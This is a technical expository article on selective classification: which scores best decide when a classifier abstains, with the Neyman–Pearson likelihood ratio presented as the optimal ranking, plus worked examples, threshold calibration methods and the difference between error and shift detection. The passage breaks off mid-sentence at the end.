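# Neyman–Pearson optimal scores for deciding when a classifier should abstain, and when combined scores stay optimal

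## Classifiers that abstain and the scores they use

In selective classification, a classifier can abstain on inputs it is likely to get wrong. A person or a slower system then handles them, such as a radiologist for a scan or a clerk for a smudged postcode. C. K. Chow of IBM worked out much of the theory for character-reading machines in a 1970 paper, later reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The same approach is now used with language models, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

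Abstaining helps only if the system abstains on the right inputs. To choose them, it needs a score, a number that ranks inputs from safest to riskiest. Most of the theory concerns which score ranks them best. A lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 supports using a likelihood ratio, the density of an input under one hypothesis divided by its density under another.

### The parts of a selective classifier

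A classifier assigns each input $x$ one of $K$ labels. A neural network does this by computing $K$ numbers, the logits $l_1, \dots, l_K$, and answering with the label whose logit is largest. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\sigma_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A classifier is calibrated if such numbers match the observed frequencies, so that 86.7% of the inputs with this output are cats, but softmax does not guarantee this.

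The selector is the rule that accepts or rejects an input before anyone uses the classifier's answer. It nearly always accepts when a score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, so a higher score means the input is safer to accept. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to compute scores for a trained classifier on a small labelled calibration set and set $\gamma$ to reach the coverage or error rate the application requires. Such scores are called post hoc because they don't require retraining the classifier.

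Coverage is the share of inputs that the selector accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs. If the selector accepts 70 of 100 inputs and the classifier is wrong on 7 of those 70, coverage is 0.70 and selective risk is 7/70, or 0.10.

Suppose also that the classifier would have been right on 80 of the 100 inputs and wrong on 20. The selector then accepted 63 of the 80 good inputs and rejected 17, a false rejection rate of 17/80, about 0.21. It accepted 7 of the 20 bad inputs, a false acceptance rate of 0.35. Abstaining has halved the error rate, from 20% to 10%, at the price of 17 correct answers. Write $\pi$ for the share of inputs that the classifier gets right, $\alpha$ for the false rejection rate and $\beta$ for the false acceptance rate. Then

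$$\text{coverage} = \pi(1-\alpha) + (1-\pi)\beta, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-\pi)\beta}{\text{coverage}}.$$

With the classifier held fixed, $\pi$ is fixed too, and a better selector can help only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### Measuring a score over all thresholds

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good inputs accepted against the share of bad inputs accepted, with one point for each threshold. The selector in the example is at 0.79 on the vertical axis and 0.35 on the horizontal. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen good input scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

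AUROC does not account for how often the classifier is wrong, but the risk-coverage curve does, because it plots selective risk against coverage. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the top softmax probability as the score, ViT-L/16-384 could classify 61.9% of the images at a 2% error rate. The selective risk of EfficientNet-V2-XL never fell below 5%, and at low coverage it rose as the selector became stricter. When Cattelan and Silva changed only the score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage.

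The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, condenses the curve into one number, and lower is better. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed it as a measure of confidence scores. On a test set of $N$ inputs, one sorts them from highest to lowest score, computes the error rate $R_{(i)}$ among the top $i$, and averages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

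Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area under the risk–coverage curve as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Because the area averages over all coverages, it can mislead a hospital that will only run the classifier at low coverage. When two curves cross, the score with the smaller area may be worse at the hospital's operating point. Liang and colleagues therefore also report the area over only the lowest 10% or 50% of coverage.

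A raw AURC is hard to compare across classifiers. A value of 0.05 could come from a perfect ranking of a poor classifier's answers, or from a random ranking of the answers of a classifier that errs 5% of the time. Cattelan and Silva's normalised version, NAURC, fixes the two ends of the scale:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}}{R - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's error rate at full coverage, which is also the expected AURC of a random ranking. $\text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}$ is the AURC of a ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one. The result is 0 for an ideal ranking and, on average, 1 for a random one.

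Suppose a classifier's answers to four inputs, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right. The running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so AURC is about 0.146. The ideal order puts the wrong answer last and has an AURC of 0.0625. With $R = 0.25$, NAURC is 0.44. If the wrong answer had come first, the ranking would have been worse than random, with an NAURC of 2.44.

### Four families of score

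*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), the paper that brought the Neyman–Pearson lemma to this problem, defines the four scores that recur below.

Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest softmax output, 0.867 in the example above. It is the standard baseline.

RLog is the gap between the two largest logits, $l^{(1)} - l^{(2)}$, which is 2 in the same example. Yann LeCun and colleagues used this gap to reject handwritten characters in 1989, and Liang and colleagues revived it for modern networks. They point out that multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes neither the classifier's answers nor the ranking of inputs by RLog, but can change their ranking by MSP.

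The other two scores measure distance. They start from the feature vector $z$, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for the input. The Mahalanobis score averages the training features of each class to get a class mean $\mu_i$, and takes the negative squared distance from $z$ to the nearest mean:

$$s(x) = -\min_i\,(z-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_i)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance of the features. Its inverse weights the distance more heavily in directions where the training data vary less.

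The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, is the negative distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training example, so it is high where training examples lie close together. It does not use class means.

### Shifted inputs

Researchers designed both distance scores for a related problem, detecting out-of-distribution inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The two distributions can differ in two ways.

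Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the set of labels stays the same. In Heng and Soh's example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats. "Cat" is still the right answer and one the classifier can give. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), which also requires the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, to stay unchanged. The looser definition applies here because the experiments with combined scores use it.

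Under semantic shift, which Liang and colleagues call label shift, the inputs belong to classes the classifier was not trained to recognize. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, so any dish it names is wrong. The two kinds of shift can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes, with the example of a camera system that may encounter an unknown object, such as a bicycle, or familiar objects at night. It could also encounter the bicycle at night.

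Detecting shifted inputs and detecting wrong answers are different tasks. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs labels 80 photographs and 20 paintings of animals, and gets 72 of the photographs and 14 of the paintings right. A perfect shift detector rejects all 20 paintings, including the 14 with correct answers, and accepts the 8 photographs with wrong answers, for a coverage of 0.80 and a selective risk of 0.10. A perfect error detector accepts only the 86 correct answers, for a coverage of 0.86 and a selective risk of 0. The tasks are closer under semantic shift, such as when a food classifier is given a selfie, because rejecting a shifted input never loses a correct answer. But even a perfect shift detector would still accept pictures of food that the classifier mislabels.

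*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors meant to catch unknown classes rely heavily on covariate shift, so they tend to flag unusual-looking images of known classes.

Which score performs better depends on the task. Liang and colleagues tested RLog and a nearest-neighbour score on EVA, a strong image classifier. On ordinary ImageNet images, RLog had an AURC of 0.024 and the nearest-neighbour score had 0.046 (lower is better). When they added images of unknown classes, the nearest-neighbour score did slightly better, with 0.108 against 0.117 for RLog.

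### Density and posterior probability

The density $p_c(x) = p(x \mid \text{correct})$ describes how concentrated the correctly classified inputs are around $x$, and $p_w(x) = p(x \mid \text{wrong})$ does the same for the misclassified ones. Each density integrates to 1 over all inputs. The posterior probability $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$ is the chance that the classifier is right on a particular input $x$. It lies between 0 and 1 for each $x$, but need not integrate to 1 over all inputs.

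In the earlier example, the classifier gets 80 of 100 inputs right and 20 wrong. If 20 of the inputs are blurred and the classifier gets 8 of these right, then blurred inputs make up 8/80, or 0.10, of the right answers and 12/20, or 0.60, of the wrong ones. These shares correspond to $p_c$ and $p_w$. The posterior probability that the classifier is right on a blurred input is 8/20, or 0.40. If two other inputs are sepia prints and the classifier gets both right, their share of the right answers is only 0.025, but their posterior is 1. A selector that ranked inputs by $p_c$ alone would wrongly reject the sepia prints before the blurred inputs, because sepia prints are rarer among the right answers even though the classifier is more likely to be right on them.

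Bayes' rule connects the quantities. With $\pi$ again the share of inputs that the classifier gets right,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For the blurred inputs, the right-hand side is (0.10/0.60) × (0.80/0.20), or 2/3, which matches 0.40/0.60. Unlike the two densities, the posterior depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. If accuracy fell to 50% while both densities stayed the same, the posterior for a blurred input would drop from 0.40 to 0.14. However, the factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the same for every input, so it does not affect their ranking.

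Under Chow's 1970 rule, a classifier computes the posterior probability of each label given the input. It answers with the most probable label unless that label's probability is below $1 - t$, in which case it rejects the input. If the computed probabilities are the true ones, the largest equals $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$. The constant $t$ depends on the losses assigned to each outcome. If a correct answer has a loss of 0, a rejection 1 and an error 10, then $t = 0.1$ and the classifier should reject whenever the largest probability is below 0.9.

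A small example in Agrawala's reprint shows that even the best possible rule can reject inputs the classifier would have gotten right. Two classes are equally common. One is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the other is uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 2.5. They overlap between 0.5 and 1, where the first class has posterior 2/3. Classifying every input gives an error rate of 1/8. Rejecting the overlap removes every error but also rejects 3/8 of the inputs, two-thirds of which would have been classified correctly.

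Chow's rule minimises a total cost, but an engineer may prefer to fix the selective risk and maximise coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that, for each of these three goals, an optimal selector thresholds the expected loss on each input. When every error counts the same, that loss is $1 - P(\text{correct} \mid x)$. The result also holds when the classifier is fixed and imperfect. A score need not equal the expected loss, as long as it ranks the inputs in the same order. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) likewise states that performance in selective classification generally is determined by how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

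In practice nobody has the true posterior, and which substitute works best depends on the network. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva measured a NAURC (lower is better) of 0.44 for MSP and 0.19 for the gap between the top two logits. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, MSP did better, with 0.18 against 0.21. More benchmarks like these could show which known score tends to rank inputs best, but not how far it falls short of the best possible score.

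## The Neyman–Pearson lemma as a rule for ranking inputs

For two distributions with known densities, the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best possible score is their likelihood ratio. An engineer needs to know this score to measure how far another one falls short of it.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson looked for rules for accepting and rejecting hypotheses that would seldom be wrong in the long run. Such a rule can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. They compared balancing these errors to a court weighing the risk of convicting an innocent person against the risk of acquitting a guilty one.

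Heng and Soh treat a selector as a rule of this kind. The null hypothesis is that the classifier's answer is right, and the alternative is that it is wrong. Abstaining rejects the null hypothesis, so the false rejection rate $\alpha$ is the probability of abstaining when the answer is right, and the false acceptance rate $\beta$ is the probability of accepting the answer when it is wrong.

### The lemma and its proof

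Suppose the densities $p_c$ and $p_w$ are known and positive on the same set of inputs. Write $P_c(A)$ and $P_w(A)$ for the shares of right and wrong answers that fall in a region $A$. If the selector accepts exactly the inputs in $A$, then $\alpha = 1 - P_c(A)$ and $\beta = P_w(A)$. For a threshold $k > 0$, let

$$A_k = \left\{x : \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \ge k\right\}.$$

The lemma is that no region with the same false rejection rate as $A_k$ has a lower false acceptance rate.

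To prove it, take any rival region $B$ with the same $\alpha$. Both regions contain the same share of the right answers, and this stays true after removing their overlap, so $P_c(A_k \setminus B) = P_c(B \setminus A_k)$. Every input in $A_k \setminus B$ has a ratio of at least $k$, so $p_w \le p_c/k$ there. Every input in $B \setminus A_k$ has a ratio below $k$, so $p_w > p_c/k$ there. Therefore

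$$P_w(A_k \setminus B) \;\le\; \frac{P_c(A_k \setminus B)}{k} \;=\; \frac{P_c(B \setminus A_k)}{k} \;\le\; P_w(B \setminus A_k).$$

Adding the overlap back to both sides gives $P_w(A_k) \le P_w(B)$. Neyman and Pearson took the same steps with rejection regions in place of acceptance regions.

Neyman and Pearson also calculated how much more often a test misses a real change when it uses a plausible but suboptimal statistic. The task was to detect, from five measurements, that the standard deviation of a population with a known mean had increased. The likelihood ratio depends on the measurements' average squared distance from the known mean, but they thought statisticians had often used the variance around the sample mean instead. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the likelihood-ratio test missed a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time, and the variance test missed it 49% of the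 time. When the standard deviation tripled, the miss rates were 11% and 17%.

### Four kinds of picture

Suppose a classifier names animals in pictures and is right 80% of the time. It receives four kinds of picture, and the selector cannot distinguish between pictures of the same kind.

| Kind of picture | $p_c$ | $p_w$ | Share of all inputs | $p_c/p_w$ | $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
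| Portraits | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 6.00 | 0.960 |
| Snapshots | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.816 |
| Drawings | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 0.857 |
| Blurred shots | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.333 |

The density of all inputs is $0.8\,p_c + 0.2\,p_w$. Ranking by this density puts snapshots first, because they are the most common. Ranking by the likelihood ratio puts portraits first, then drawings, then snapshots. Drawings are rare, but they rank above snapshots because the classifier gets them right slightly more often.

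A selector that accepts only snapshots keeps half of the right answers, so $\alpha = 0.50$, and lets through 45% of the wrong ones. A likelihood-ratio selector with the same $\alpha$ should let through fewer wrong answers, but no threshold gives exactly $\alpha = 0.50$. Accepting only portraits and drawings gives $\alpha = 0.55$. Lowering the threshold below the snapshots' ratio of 1.11 accepts all the snapshots at once, and $\alpha$ drops to 0.05.

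Randomising at the threshold solves this problem. If the selector accepts all portraits, all drawings and a random 10% of the snapshots, it keeps 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50 of the right answers. It lets through 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.045 = 0.195 of the wrong ones, less than half of what the snapshot selector lets through.

The lemma extends to randomised selectors. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that a selector accepts $x$, and let $a^*(x)$ be 1 where the ratio exceeds $k$, 0 where it is below $k$, and anything from 0 to 1 where it equals $k$. For any rival $a$ and every input $x$,

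$$\bigl(a^*(x) - a(x)\bigr)\bigl(p_c(x) - k\,p_w(x)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

Where the ratio exceeds $k$, neither factor can be negative, because $a^*$ is at its maximum. Where the ratio is below $k$, neither can be positive. The product is therefore never negative, and integrating it over all inputs shows that the extra share of right answers that $a^*$ accepts is at least $k$ times the extra share of wrong ones. So if the rival accepts at least as many right answers as $a^*$, it must also accept at least as many wrong ones.

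If the ratio varies continuously, the inputs exactly at the threshold have probability zero and randomising is unnecessary. Heng and Soh's version of the lemma omits randomisation by assuming that some threshold gives exactly the target $\alpha$. The selector also doesn't need to choose among boundary inputs at random, because the optimality conditions that Franc and colleagues derived fix only the total share of them that it accepts. Any way of choosing that share from the inputs alone does equally well.

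### Scores that give the same ranking

A selector only compares scores with a threshold, so a strictly increasing transformation of the likelihood ratio leaves the set of achievable selectors unchanged. For example, the logarithm turns the four ratios into 1.79, 0.11, 0.41 and −2.08 without changing their order. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (Ngairangbam and Spannowsky, 2026) states that a score is optimal at every tolerated error rate if and only if it is a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio.

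"Monotonic", the word Heng and Soh also use, has to mean strictly increasing here. A decreasing function would reverse the ranking, and one with flat stretches would create ties. Suppose an engineer caps the ratio at 1.5, so that portraits tie with drawings. At a coverage of 0.25, the best selector accepts only portraits and has a selective risk of 4%. A selector using the capped score can only pick at random from portraits and drawings, which gives a risk of 7.7%. At coverages of 0.39 and above, both selectors accept every portrait and drawing, so the cap doesn't increase the risk.

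The posterior probability that the classifier is right is one of these transformations, because its odds are the likelihood ratio times the constant $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the classifier's accuracy. For drawings the odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, which gives the 0.857 in the table.

The lemma therefore recovers Chow's rule, which accepts an input when the posterior is at least $1 - t$. In terms of the likelihood ratio, that condition is

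$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \;\ge\; \frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With $t = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.8$, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so Chow's rule accepts only portraits. Chow derived the threshold from the losses assigned to errors and rejections, and Neyman and Pearson derived it from a tolerated error rate, but both rules rank the inputs in the same order.

This also means that the lemma cannot improve on a posterior that is already correct. It is useful in practice because it offers a second way to approximate the same ranking. An engineer who distrusts the classifier's probabilities can try to estimate the two densities, or their ratio, from other quantities, such as distances between feature vectors.

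### Lowest risk at every coverage

The lemma compares selectors with the same false rejection rate, but users of selective classifiers usually compare selectors at the same coverage. Heng and Soh state that the likelihood ratio gives the lowest selective risk at any coverage, which follows from the lemma with one more step.

On the ROC plot, which has $1-\alpha$ on the vertical axis and $\beta$ on the horizontal, all selectors with coverage $c$ lie on the line

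$$\pi(1-\alpha) + (1-\pi)\beta = c,$$

which slopes downwards. Their selective risk is $(1-\pi)\beta/c$, so the best of them is the one furthest to the left. Take any rival on this line. By the lemma, the likelihood ratio's ROC curve passes through the rival's point or above it. Since that curve rises from left to right and the line falls, they must meet at the rival's point or to its left. The likelihood-ratio selector at the meeting point has the same coverage as the rival and no higher risk.

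In the picture example, the area under the ROC curve is 0.75 for the likelihood ratio and 0.62 for the input density. At a coverage of 0.49, the difference in risk is large. Ranking by density accepts only the snapshots. Wrong answers on snapshots make up 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 of all inputs, so the selective risk is 0.09/0.49, or 18.4%. Abstaining at random would give 20%.

Ranking by likelihood ratio accepts all portraits and drawings, which together make up 0.39 of the inputs. The remaining 0.10 has to come from the snapshots, so the selector accepts a random 0.10/0.49 of them, or about 20%. As fractions of all inputs, the accepted wrong answers are 0.010 on portraits, 0.020 on drawings and 0.018 on snapshots. The selective risk is 0.048/0.49, or 9.9%.

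*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives a shorter proof that does not use the ROC curve. The proof compares acceptance probabilities input by input, as above, but uses the expected loss on each input instead of the two densities. The paper also proves that extra information never raises the lowest achievable risk at a given coverage. Suppose a selector cannot distinguish portraits from snapshots. The merged group has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, which puts it ahead of drawings, and the lowest achievable risk at a coverage of 0.49 rises from 9.9% to 13.5%. Similarly, a score computed from the logits alone is optimal only among selectors that use only the logits, even if it equals the exact likelihood ratio of the logits.

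### What the lemma takes for granted

Both hypotheses must be simple, Neyman and Pearson's term for a hypothesis that completely specifies a probability distribution. A composite hypothesis leaves something open, such as which kind of unfamiliar input will appear, so there may be no single best ranking. Ngairangbam and Spannowsky add that the two hypotheses must be exhaustive, meaning that the data cannot come from a third source. "Right" and "wrong" are exhaustive by definition, but each specifies a distribution only once the mix of inputs is fixed.

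The lemma also requires known densities, which are never available for photographs or text, so Heng and Soh describe practical scores as approximations to the ratio or as substitutes that rank inputs in the same order. The lemma does not provide a way to estimate the ratio or bound the harm from a poor estimate.

The classifier stays fixed throughout, because retraining it would change which answers are right and therefore both densities. Franc and colleagues showed that even when one may choose both the classifier and the selector, an optimal pair always includes the Bayes classifier, which gives the answer with the lowest expected loss on each input. So one can still choose the classifier first and the selector afterwards.

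Finally, every error must carry the same loss. Suppose the loss is 10 for an error on a portrait and 1 for any other error. The expected loss is then 0.40 for portraits, 0.18 for snapshots, 0.14 for drawings and 0.67 for blurred shots. Portraits fall from first place to third, although their likelihood ratio has not changed.

Even when all of this holds, someone has to decide how many right answers to give up in order to stop a wrong one. Neyman and Pearson wrote that this balance "must be left to the investigator".

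### Setting the threshold from a sample

Suppose a hospital decides that its selector may accept at most 5% of the classifier's wrong answers. If it scores a sample of wrong answers and sets the threshold so that 5% of them pass, the selector may still accept more than 5% of wrong answers overall. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, drawn from two overlapping normal distributions. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation did no better.

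Their work belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps one error rate below a chosen limit and minimises the other. Their "umbrella algorithm" trains a score on part of the data and holds back $n$ examples of the class whose errors matter more. For the hospital, these would be $n$ wrong answers. The algorithm then sorts the scores of these $n$ examples from lowest to highest and uses the $k$-th as the threshold. The selector accepts only inputs that score above it.

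The threshold is too low only if at least $k$ of the held-back scores fall below the point that the top 5% of wrong answers exceed. Each score does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others. For a general limit $\alpha_0$ in place of 5%, the probability of breaking the limit is therefore at most

$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha_0)^j \alpha_0^{\,n-j}.$$

The algorithm picks the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is at most some tolerance $\delta$, such as 0.05. With 100 held-back wrong answers, it chooses the second-highest score as the threshold. With 1,000, it lets 38 (3.8%) pass, which leaves a safety margin below 5% that the obvious method lacks.

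If the sample is too small, no threshold can keep the probability of breaking the limit below $\delta$. The strictest choice, the highest held-back score, breaks the limit with probability $(1-\alpha_0)^n$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires $n \ge \log\delta/\log(1-\alpha_0)$, which is 59 when $\alpha_0$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the hospital would need to label about 1,180 inputs to find 59 errors. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer dataset with only 31 mesothelioma patients. They avoid this minimum sample size by assuming that both classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix and calculating a threshold from the fitted distributions. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends the umbrella algorithm to several ordered classes. It sets the thresholds one after another,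 accounting for the earlier ones so that the later ones need not be overly strict.

The umbrella guarantee holds for any score, even a bad one, so it doesn't show that the score is useful. A random score meets the hospital's limit by accepting 5% of right and wrong answers alike. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the selective risk is still 20%. A score that accepts half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones has a selective risk of 2.4%. The guarantee limits $\beta$, but only a ranking close to that of the likelihood ratio keeps many right answers at that limit.

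### Ranking by loss and reward

In a footnote, Neyman and Pearson set aside the case in which someone uses the accepted samples and discards the rest. They wrote that other ideas of value might then matter, and that the problem would be "no longer the simple one of discriminating between hypotheses". Selective classification is often such a case, because some accepted answers are worth more than others.

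Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the lemma to cases where accepting an input brings a reward and may cause a loss, both between 0 and 1. In drug discovery, the reward could reflect a compound's novelty, and the loss could be the money spent developing a compound that turns out not to work. Let $r(x)$ be the expected reward and $l(x)$ the expected loss from accepting $x$. If the budget limits the expected loss per incoming input, counting rejected inputs as zero, the best selector accepts inputs in increasing order of $l(x)/r(x)$. The argument for randomised selectors above also proves this, with reward in place of $p_c$ and loss in place of $p_w$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and the loss is 1 for a wrong one, $l(x)/r(x)$ is the odds of an error, which gives the same ranking as Chow's.

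The best ranking changes if the limit applies to the average loss per accepted input, which is the selective risk when every error costs 1. For a limit $\alpha_0$, Bai and Jin show that the selector should then rank by

$$\frac{l(x) - \alpha_0}{r(x)},$$

again from lowest to highest. Inputs with an expected loss below $\alpha_0$ pull the average down and make room for riskier ones.

These two rankings can differ. Suppose that accepting a portrait is worth 0.2, because staff can label portraits quickly, that accepting any other picture is worth 1, and that every error has a loss of 1. Under a total budget, portraits have a ratio of 0.04/0.2 = 0.20 and rank third, behind drawings at 0.14 and snapshots at 0.18. Under a 10% limit on the average, portraits score (0.04 − 0.10)/0.2 = −0.30 and rank first, because their 4% error rate is below the limit and accepting them allows more of the other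 pictures to be accepted.

Bai and Jin also provide thresholds. For the total budget, their procedure adds up the losses on whichever of $n$ labelled calibration inputs rank at least as safe as the new input. It accepts the new input if this sum plus 1, divided by $n+1$, is within the budget. With 99 calibration inputs and a budget of 0.05, it accepts an input when the classifier made at most four errors on the inputs ranked at least as safe. The procedure keeps the expected loss within the budget for any sample size and any score, provided the calibration and test inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The optimality of the ranking, however, holds only in the limit of a large calibration sample. Dividing by the reward seems to matter less in practice than in the picture example. Bai and Jin report that it rarely changed the ranking much in real datasets,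 although it affected decisions in some of their simulations.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, use the likelihood ratio in a single rule that both chooses the label and decides when to abstain. Their problem has two classes, with densities $f_1$ and $f_2$. A user sets a separate error limit for each class, which applies to the members of that class that receive a label. The aim is to leave as few inputs undecided as possible.

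Rava and Gang prove that an optimal rule needs only the ratio $f_1(x)/f_2(x)$ and two thresholds. The rule assigns class 1 above the upper threshold and class 2 below the lower one, and abstains in between, with randomisation at the thresholds if necessary. To prove this, they take any rule that meets both error limits and move its class 1 labels to the inputs with the highest ratios and its class 2 labels to those with the lowest, keeping the number of inputs in each class the same. This cannot increase either error rate or change the number of abstentions.

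When the densities are unknown, a trained score replaces the ratio, and both thresholds are chosen on a separate calibration sample. This procedure meets both limits with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, even if the score is poor, but it abstains more often than the optimal rule. In a simulation with two normal distributions whose means were two standard deviations apart and a 10% limit on each error, the optimal rule left 19.4% of inputs undecided, while the calibrated procedure, with 500 calibration examples per class, left 42.2% undecided. When the means were three standard deviations apart, the optimal rule left 0% undecided and the calibrated procedure left 1.7%.

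Rava and Gang also tested the procedure on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended within two years. On average, it left 35.5% of people unclassified with both error limits at 30%, 64.0% at 25%, and 95.8% at 20%. The optimal rule for these data is unknown, so we cannot tell how much of the abstention comes from overlap between the classes and how much from an imperfect score or a limited calibration sample.

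## Wrong answers or shifted inputs: choosing the two hypotheses

The lemma gives the best ranking for a particular pair of distributions, so a score is optimal only with respect to that pair. The best score is $p_c/p_w$ for separating right answers from wrong ones, and $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ for separating in-distribution inputs, with density $p_{\text{in}}$, from shifted ones, with density $p_{\text{out}}$.

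These two scores can disagree. Suppose a wildlife park trains a classifier on pictures from its daytime cameras and then adds night cameras, which come to supply half of all pictures. Most night pictures are grey, but the day cameras also take some grey pictures at dusk.

| Kind of picture | $p_{\text{in}}$ (day) | $p_{\text{out}}$ (night) | Accuracy | $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ | $p_c/p_w$ |
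|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, animal in the open | 0.70 | 0.10 | 98% | 7.00 | 12.2 |
| Colour, animal half hidden | 0.20 | 0.05 | 50% | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Grey, animal in the open | 0.08 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.13 | 2.24 |
| Grey, animal half hidden | 0.02 | 0.25 | 30% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A classifier usually recognises a zebra standing in the open, even in a grey picture that probably comes from a shifted distribution. When the zebra is half hidden in grass, the classifier is wrong half the time, although the picture is in colour and probably resembles the training data. The likelihood ratio for wrong answers and the one for shifted inputs therefore rank these two pictures in opposite orders.

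At a coverage of 0.525, ranking by $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ accepts all the colour pictures and has a selective risk of 13.4%. Ranking by $p_c/p_w$ replaces the colour pictures of half-hidden animals with grey pictures of animals in the open, and the risk falls to 3.9%. But it is worse at detecting the shift, because it rejects 27% of the day pictures and accepts 32% of the night pictures, compared with 10% and 15% for $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$.

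The two pairs of hypotheses coincide if the classifier is right on every in-distribution input and wrong on every shifted one, but real classifiers make some errors on in-distribution inputs. A selector that should reject both errors and shifted inputs therefore needs a rule that uses evidence of both.

### What out-of-distribution benchmarks measure

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) use the lemma in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* to show that detecting shifted inputs, a common test of a model's uncertainty estimates, can be the wrong test. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove. Many scores for it estimate the regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus the lowest achievable expected loss. If 60% of people label a blurry image "cat" and 40% label it "dog", answering "cat" gives the lowest achievable error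 rate, 0.4, and so a regret of 0. Answering "dog" gives an error rate of 0.6 and a regret of 0.2.

By the lemma, the best score on an out-of-distribution benchmark depends only on the two input densities. Relabelling every image or replacing the classifier would not change that score, although either could change the regret.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on several tasks, using datasets with several human labels per input to estimate the true label probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small images, the ranking by regret was nearly unrelated to the ranking by shift detection. The rank correlation was 0.18 when the shifted images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not. Rankings from two random seeds of the regret task had a correlation of 0.93, so noise does not explain the disagreement.

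The ranking by selective prediction, in contrast, had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret. A method's rank on the shift benchmark was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work in a selector. But the size of the disagreement varied by dataset. On faces labelled by apparent age, shift detection and regret had correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. The comparison also used only one network architecture per dataset. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers must state which decision an uncertainty estimate should support.

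Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using such scores for shift detection at all. They argue that uncertainty-based detectors conflate uncertainty about an input with a shift in the input, and that feature-based detectors conflate distance from the training data with a shift. In the park, an uncertainty-based detector would flag the zebra in the grass. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

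### Density without a denominator

The proof of the lemma works for any two densities, so putting $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ in place of $p_c$ and $p_w$ gives the best shift detector. It accepts $x$ when

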